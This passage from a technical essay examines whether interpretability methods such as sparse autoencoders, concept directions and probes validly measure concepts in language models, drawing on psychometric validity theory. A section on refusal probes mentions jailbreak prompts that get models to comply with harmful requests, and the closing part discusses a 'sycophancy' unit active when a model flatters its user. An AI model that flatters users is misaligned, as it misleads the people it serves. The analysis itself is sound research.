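Psychologists would call this evidence of reliability. Both halves contain stories by the same two writers, who followed the same instructions. If the writers usually make warm characters empathetic, that habit will affect both halves equally, and repeating the estimate will never reveal it.

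Campbell and Fiske would compare directions obtained by different methods, and changing the writer of the stories is a modest change of method. In Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between a concept's directions from two writers' stories was 0.87. For a typical concept, then, changing the writer moved the direction by more than the difference between the warmth and empathy directions. Warmth itself may do better than the median, since directions for emotional concepts were among the most stable when the researchers changed the prompt format. By Campbell and Fiske's stricter standard, two measures of one trait by different methods should agree better than measures of two traits by the same method. These figures leave in doubt whether warmth and empathy meet that standard.

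The directions from one writer's stories still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUC of at least 0.993. As in Klein's study, classification accuracy only loosely constrains the direction.

The relations among the concepts were more stable than the directions themselves. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed its cosines with the other 1,035. The median rank correlation of these lists between models from three companies was 0.987. The coordinates of two models are unrelated, so one cannot directly compare the warmth direction in Qwen with the one in Llama. But warmth has nearly the same position among the other concepts in both models, so Cronbach and Meehl's principle for saying that two procedures measure the same thing applies.

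However, all the directions came from the same stories, so some of the shared structure may reflect the stories. In most pairs, word counts alone were enough to identify the story that expressed the concept. Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, because replacing the 60 most distinctive words barely changed the direction for eight of ten concepts. Scoring real conversations or web pages with the directions also turned up examples of every concept, although a language model used as a judge accepted only about half of the top-scoring texts as examples.

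Methods that differ more can give more seriously conflicting results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines which language a multilingual model uses internally when it works on a text in another language, such as French. One kind of probe measures how activations cluster by language. Another translates a middle layer's activations into words, as though the model were about to produce its output. The second gave a stronger impression that models work in English, while the first detected the language earlier in the network. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, either one of the measures is poor or "internal language" covers two attributes. A report that a model "thinks in English" should therefore name the probe used.

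### The case for networks in language models

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who study language models should prefer Cronbach and Meehl's account to Borsboom's. He writes about capabilities, such as reasoning, that people infer from a model's benchmark scores.

Borsboom's account requires reasoning to exist in the model. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it in people. He considers three replies:

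- A realist could appeal to mechanisms that interpretability researchers have found inside networks. He thinks these mostly concern narrow matters, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.
- A realist could stop talking about capabilities in models. He considers this too restrictive, because such talk helps people to describe and predict what models do.
- A realist could say that a capability is simply the behaviour. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, so only a network of correlations would be left.

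A nomological network gives "reasoning" a meaning without settling whether reasoning exists. Freiesleben would start with the standard theory of human cognitive abilities, which specifies the tasks that make up reasoning and implies that reasoning should correlate with working memory. Other research suggests that reasoning should be nearly independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher designs a test for each task, combines the results into capability scores for all the models on a leaderboard, and checks whether the correlations match these predictions. If they don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is immature, though he allows that the human theory may not fit language models.

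Borsboom objected that psychology's networks are too loose to single out one attribute. Freiesleben answers that this is a practical limitation. Psychologists have difficulty giving the same people tests of many constructs, but researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same language model.

A correlation needs many test-takers as well as many tests, and the answer does not account for this. A hundred benchmarks on one model give a hundred scores and no correlations, so Freiesleben has to compare models, and there may not be many of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a personality questionnaire designed for language models with a standard one for people. The largest of the 25 correlations between the two sets of traits was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was statistically significant after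 a correction for the number of comparisons. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.77, which is consistent with either a weak or a strong relation.

A score's relations to other measures may also shift with the model, the wording of the prompt or the format of the test. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this "nomological instability" and lists it among the threats to psychological research on language models. In one example, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences.

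### Does the argument carry over to features?

The point about easy testing holds better for features than for capabilities. Texts play the role of test-takers for a feature, and one model can read as many as a researcher likes. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 conversations and 128,000 web passages for examples of their concepts. A researcher can also compare a text with a copy that differs in one respect, as Klein did, whereas a psychologist can't test the same pupil with a different upbringing. Borsboom's complaint about loose networks is therefore less serious for a tennis feature than for intelligence. If a rival attribute fits the network, a researcher can usually write texts that distinguish the two.

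Avoiding questions about existence helps less with network features. If a feature's score is a measure of the text, few people will doubt that being about tennis is a real property of texts, so Borsboom's first condition is easily met. If the claim is that the network has the concept of tennis, people want to know whether that concept exists in the network. The correlations between scores and texts would be the same whether the model used the feature or ignored it.

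Freiesleben's method also needs a theory to start from. Psychologists spent decades developing their theory of reasoning. For tennis, we already know some laws, such as that all tennis is sport. His advice to suspect the tests first seems right for SAEs, since their training objective is known to cause absorption. But for many concepts in Scherbakov and colleagues' list, such as warmth and empathy, nobody has a theory of how closely they should be related, so a cosine of 0.943 could mean that the directions are flawed or that the concepts really are that similar.

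### Features without a name

The hardest case for this standard is an SAE unit for which people have no word. Suppose one is active on recipes, some prayers and flat-pack furniture instructions, but not on car manuals, and nobody can think of a phrase that covers the pattern. Cronbach and Meehl's account seems to suit such a unit well, because the laws define the construct and a name is optional. They discussed a similar case, a questionnaire scale that picked out both careless hunters and Broadway actors. A researcher can record which other units are active at the same time, which next words the unit promotes and which edits switch it off, and then predict how it will respond to new texts.

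We couldn't use most of the tests in this section, though. Klein needs labels for the target, Klotz and colleagues need people's annotations, and Scherbakov and colleagues need a one-sentence description for the story-writers. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the annotations. A unit that tracks a real but unfamiliar property would do as badly on their method as a unit that tracks nothing.

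A second SAE that learns a unit active on the same texts could provide convergent evidence. But two SAEs trained on the same activations with similar objectives are nearly the same method, so they could share a mistake, such as learning "blue square" but not "blue".

Discriminant evidence is even harder to get, because without a target concept nothing counts as irrelevant. Activity on prayers is an error for a unit called "recipes", but for an unnamed unit it is part of the pattern, as is activity on anything else. The researcher's predictions about new texts can still fail, so the proposed network of relations has some content. But even if all the predictions succeed, nobody can say how well the unit measures the property, because the only description of the property is what the unit does.

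## Judging features by existence and causation

Borsboom's first condition is that the attribute exists. This condition is easy to meet for a property of texts, such as being about tennis, but much harder for a feature of the network, because an activation can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways. The claim that a tennis feature exists in GPT-2 implies that one of these ways is better than the rest, for a reason that doesn't depend on which SAE a researcher trained.

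### A postulate about atoms

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues gives such a reason. It postulates that a network has a fixed set of M directions, and that every activation is exactly

x = Σ_i z_i a_i

with at most K of the scores z_i different from zero. This is the decoder equation of an SAE without the error term, but here the directions belong to the network. M can be much larger than the number of coordinates.

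The directions must also be spread out enough that no mixture of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. This makes it possible to recover the scores from the activation. If two different sets of scores gave the same activation, their difference would give a mixture of at most 2K directions that cancels completely, which the postulate rules out.

From this, Peng and colleagues prove that there is essentially one best set of features. The proof assumes that every combination of K features occurs in the inputs and that the features' strengths vary freely. Suppose M is 10,000 and K is 20. Any well-behaved set of directions that describes every activation exactly must use at least 20 of them for some inputs. If the set has fewer than 10,000 directions, it must use at least 40 for some inputs. If it has exactly 10,000 and never uses more than 20, it is the original set in a different order.

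They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning could save a word by calling the whole scene a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, they would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The theorem does not apply to the toy experiment where SAEs learned "blue square", because the colour and the shape always had the same strength, which violates the richness assumption. The theorem also doesn't show that any real network has atoms. Peng and colleagues remark that a conclusion as strong as the theorem's could be a reason to doubt the postulate.

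### Testing the theory with SAEs of different sizes

Nobody knows how many atoms a network would have, and real SAEs are probably too small to hold them all, so the theory has to cover that case. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE that is too small will learn the atoms most common in its training texts, as long as its limit on active units is right and its error is close to the lowest possible for its size. An atom is certain to be included if it is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the SAE.

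Three predictions follow:

- Many units in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the units for whatever is common in both.
- A large enough SAE should have units for broad and narrow concepts at the same time, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 from Google and llama-embed-nemotron-8b from NVIDIA. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on each model and counted two units as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-unit SAEs, 73% of units for the Google model and 69% for the NVIDIA model had a match in every larger SAE. When they matched units by their activity on texts instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

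For the second prediction, they trained SAEs of 16,384 units on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. When they compared principal components computed from the same collections, most pairs shared no directions and none shared more than 15%.

The third prediction conflicts with the usual observation that broad units break up as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues looked at units for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often one such unit was active on words with four different beginnings:

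| Units in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. This is called absorption, and it was absent from the largest SAE. However, the largest SAE was also allowed 128 active units at a time, while the middle one was allowed only 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared. So the broad unit may have returned because of the looser limit rather than the SAE's larger size.

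### What would refute the theory?

The theory has passed three tests that it could have failed. Larger SAEs did not replace nearly all the units of smaller ones, SAEs trained on different texts shared more than principal components do, and broad units reappeared when the limit on active units was high.

The tests were not very severe, though, because the theory doesn't predict how many units should recur. If the frequency of atoms falls as the inverse square of their rank, the theorem guarantees a number that grows only with the square root of the SAE's size. For 4,096 units, that is 64 times an unknown constant. A result of 70% is probably far above the guaranteed number, but 10% might also have counted as "many".

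The theory could also explain why some units do not recur. In the Google model's SAE with 4,096 units, one unit was active on mathematical transforms and on the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which is about the Transformers films and toys. The largest SAE had separate units for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Peng and colleagues call the mixed unit a molecule, which small SAEs form from atoms that tend to occur together. This is plausible here, but the theory needs an independent way to recognize molecules, because otherwise any unstable unit could be called one. Peng and colleagues use the units of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but those could be molecules too.

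The evidence also covers only two models, both embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside other language models next, so the theory has no direct support yet for a unit in GPT-2. The largest SAE on each embedding model has 131,072 units. About 11,000 of these, or about 8%, had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, including units for mechanical bearings and for milkvetch plants. That is impressive for such specific subjects, but most units had no counterpart at that level.

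Recurrence is only a kind of reliability. Two SAEs might find the same units because the network has those features, or because the texts contain recurring words and subjects. Principal components come from the same texts and do not recur, so shared text alone does not make every method's units recur. A stricter check is to run the same method on an untrained network.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

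In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI, where several methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with versions whose weights were random, including the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each word every time it appeared.

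They trained SAEs on all the versions and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe 100 units from each. The same model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the unit. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

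The descriptions do not show how units in trained and random models differ in what they respond to. In the largest model before training, one unit was active on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "Fest". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the activity was spread more widely in later layers. In random models, most units in every layer were active on only one word or a few. Only trained models had many units that were active on a variety of words and still fitted their descriptions.

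It is not surprising that an untrained network keeps track of words. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few word directions, x = Σ z_i a_i. Multiplying by a matrix W of random weights gives

Wx = Σ z_i (W a_i)

which is the same scores with new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues a small random network with such steps preserved this kind of structure, and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

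The atomic theory is consistent with this result. Its postulate does not require a network to be trained, so a random network could have atoms, and they would mostly be words. But then finding atoms in a network is not evidence that it has learned any concepts. The "papers" unit also meets Borsboom's conditions for a valid measure of a property of the text. Texts differ in whether they contain the word "papers", and this difference causes differences in the unit's score, even in an untrained network.

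Heap and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust high average scores for descriptions, though they leave open whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. The result also suggests testing the atomic theory by training SAEs of increasing size on a random embedding model. If those SAEs also kept 70% of their units as they grew, the recurrence in trained models would be weak evidence of what the models had learned.

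### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE rather than the network. They first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. Each activation had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. In a version where some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

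This fits the atomic theory, which predicts that SAEs learn the most common atoms first. The version in which all the features were equally common fits the theory less well. TopK found 99.9% of them, but another design found only 3 out of 3,200 while accounting for about 67% of the variance. The SAEs had as many units as there were features, so a near-perfect SAE should have found them all. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies only to SAEs whose error is close to the lowest possible, and these were far from it. But a researcher with real activations does not know the lowest possible error, and so can't tell whether the theorem applies. Peng and colleagues used the TopK design, which did best here.

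Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with partly random SAEs. In one version, the decoder's directions were frozen at random values. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction started at random and could turn by at most 37 degrees. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. When a language model had to predict each unit's activity from its description, the average score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones. Causal editing tests whether changing units can, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the trained ones scored 0.72.

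Soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A direction that turns 37 degrees towards a target at right angles to it ends with a cosine of 0.6 with the target, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on causal editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.63, and accounted for only about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE.

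However, in an SAE with completely random decoder directions, the best single unit for a concept such as a news topic classified texts as accurately as in a trained SAE (0.70 in both). Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. So a researcher who searches a large SAE for a tennis unit and finds one that sorts texts well has not shown that the SAE found a feature of the network.

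These comparisons remove some of the evidence for SAE features but don't contradict the atomic theory, since none of the scores measures whether a unit is an atom. Recurrence is a better test, because two SAEs with separately drawn random directions would have almost no matches at a cosine similarity of 0.7. The SAEs do need separate starting points, because SAEs that start from the same random directions and stay near them would match whether or not the network has atoms.

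### Knockoff units

The salmon's brain seemed to respond because the researchers tested many places in it at once without correcting for the number of tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied such a correction to the 512 most active of the 32,768 units in an SAE on the smallest Pythia model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

For each unit, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial variable that correlates with the other units as the real one does but carries no extra information about whether the review is positive. A classifier then learned to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, real and knockoff. Each unit's statistic W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a unit is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values is an estimate of how many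 strongly positive ones are due to chance. At a cut-off of 0.158, 129 units passed. Since the procedure limits the estimated share of false discoveries to 10%, at most 11 units can have had a W below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the units carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a unit can represent a concept well even if that concept is unrelated to sentiment. A tennis unit, for example, would probably fail the test because tennis has little to do with whether someone liked a film. The procedure also limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so some of the rejected units may be relevant. The limit on false discoveries is guaranteed only if the knockoffs imitate the units' real distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated with a normal distribution even though SAE scores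 are zero most of the time.

The knockoff test is useful for finding units related to sentiment. It doesn't bear on the atomic theory, which isn't about which atoms predict sentiment. It also would not catch the problem that Heap and colleagues found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a network with random weights, presumably because the words were still detectable. A unit for "awful" in an untrained network could pass the test for the same reason.

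### Two causal arrows

Borsboom's second condition is that differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. For the tennis unit, this means that the topic of the text must affect the unit's activity. Researchers test this by editing the text, as Klein did when rewriting what a restaurant review said about the service. Whether the feature affects the network's output is a separate causal question. To test it, researchers keep the text the same, change the feature's activation and observe the output.

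To claim that a score measures a property of texts, we need only the first arrow, from the property to the score. A word-counting script and a unit in an untrained network both have this arrow. To claim that the network uses the concept of tennis, we also need the second arrow, from the score to what the network does.

A unit can also have a strong effect on the output without measuring anything obvious. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that attached arbitrary labels to pairs of words. The model had to find a pair among other words and give its label. Nine units in one SAE were active on nearly all such prompts. Removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other units with similar activity left it at about 94%. The words in the prompts were random, so no topic explains the units' activity. If the units measure anything, it is probably that the prompt calls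 for this kind of lookup.

Philosophers of mind have a similar pair of ideas. Chalmers divides theories of what a state represents into those based on information (what the state correlates with or what causes it) and those based on use (what the state causes). Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories work better for abstract concepts but often don't determine a single meaning. Many theories now combine the two approaches.

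One of Chalmers's examples passes both tests. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. They then changed the activation for a black tile on one square to the activation for a white tile, and the network's next moves fit the altered board. So the state of the board affected the activation, and the activation affected the moves.

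If changing the activation has no effect, the network may still be using the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour, so removing one can leave the output unchanged because another takes over.

### What the evidence about refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about networks by the kind of claim it can support. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

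| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse | Researchers can decode refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new jailbreaks |
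| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

By the same reasoning, a label that predicts which new texts activate an SAE unit doesn't show that the unit has any role in the network's behaviour.

Refusal is also an odd thing for a probe to measure on Borsboom's definition. The model refuses after it has computed the activation, so the refusal can't have caused the score. Joshi and colleagues note that the layer may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both that layer and the model's refusal. The harmfulness of the request is an obvious candidate. The probe's score and the refusal would then be two effects of one cause, like thunder and lightning in Borsboom's example. The score could be a valid measure of how harmful the request is,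 even though it is labeled "refusal".

Changing the activations can't by itself show whether the probe's direction represents harmfulness or refusal. If a change along the direction makes the model refuse, the activation affects refusal, but the direction could still represent harmfulness. A researcher would also have to vary the requests, for example by including harmless ones that the model refuses, and see whether the probe's score follows the harm or the refusal.

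### When two attributes always occur together

Editing only works if the attributes can vary independently. Suppose that in a collection of texts, every film review is favourable and every restaurant review is hostile. A unit that is active on the film reviews might measure the topic or the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE that learns from pairs of texts and, under certain assumptions, provably recovers the concepts that change between them. If sentiment and topic always change together, the SAE recovers something that reflects neither of them separately. The researchers compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet would distinguish them.

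The unit might respond to films, to praise, or partly to each. To test this, the researcher writes a hostile film review, runs it through the network and sees whether the unit is active. In Borsboom's terms, the researcher is trying to find out which attribute makes a difference to the score. The original texts could not have answered that, however many more of them the researcher collected.

Other pairs of attributes are hard to edit separately. When Klein tried to change which group a comment mentions without changing how toxic it is, most of the edits failed. If no text could have one attribute without the other, nobody can test the first arrow for each attribute separately. A realist would say that one of them may still be the cause, though nobody can find out which. On a positivist reading of Cronbach and Meehl, there may be no difference to find, because two constructs with all the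 same laws are the same construct.

The atomic theory agrees with the second view, at least for features that occur together in the same proportion on every possible input. One combined direction would describe those inputs as well as two separate ones, with fewer features, so by the theory's standard there would be one atom. An atom therefore differs from an attribute in Borsboom's sense, because Borsboom counts two perfectly correlated attributes as two.

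The second arrow can sometimes help. A researcher could add the unit's direction to the activations for a neutral text. If the model then writes something favourable that has nothing to do with films, it uses the feature as a sign of approval. But if the later layers learned from texts in which approval and films always appeared together, the model may write a favourable film review, and the ambiguity remains. In that case, the network may not distinguish the two at all.

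### Does realism ask too much of broad capabilities?

Freiesleben objected to Borsboom's standard, arguing that nobody can say what it would mean for reasoning to exist in a model. The objection has some merit, because we have no way to check for reasoning apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In contrast, people can check whether a text is about tennis by reading it, and checking whether a square holds a black tile is even easier.

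But asking whether an attribute exists can expose bad measurements. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. It may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They think human personality questionnaires can mislead in the same way when given to language models. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, about half the statements may be reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of about 3. Average human scores on the five main traits run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like an ordinary person even though its answers have nothing to do with the statements.

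Sühr and colleagues think nobody can prove that language models lack personalities. They recommend testing whether the questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way for models and people, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl could run the same test, because the constant answers would also produce the wrong correlations between items. So the example supports asking what a score measures, but it doesn't show that only a realist would ask.

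Realism has an advantage if a broad capability has a cause inside the network that researchers can find. Hoang and colleagues compared the units involved in several tasks that depend on the prompt. In one SAE, five units were active on nearly all prompts for copying a word that had followed a pattern earlier, nine were active on nearly all prompts for the labelling task, and four units were in both sets. These shared units could be a common cause of success on both tasks, which a correlation between two benchmark scores could not establish. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers removed each task's whole set together, so they did not isolate the effect of the four shared units.

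Nobody has found anything like this for reasoning in general. A realist therefore has to say that a reasoning benchmark may be an index of several abilities, and that it is premature to call it a measurement of one capability. That seems a fair description of the evidence, but Freiesleben's correlations are more useful to a company that has to choose a model this week.

### Features that are not concepts

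Even a feature that passes both causal tests may not be a concept. Chalmers discusses an SAE with 34 million units that Anthropic trained on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers treats the unit as a plausible concept, though it also responded to other bridges.

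Another unit, labeled "sycophancy", was active when the model was flattering the user. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the unit may correspond to a disposition or character trait of the model. Chalmers allows that the concept might also be active, for instance if the model has the goal of being sycophantic, but the results don't show this. He suggests that other units may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or for attitudes, such as the model's uncertainty.

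Varying the model's inputs could help to separate these cases. If the sycophancy unit is active when the model reads a critical essay about courtiers who flatter a king, it seems to respond to the subject of flattery. If it is active only while the model itself is flattering someone, "sycophancy" describes what the model is doing. The unit may then even help cause the flattery, in which case its score would predict the flattery without measuring it in Borsboom's sense.
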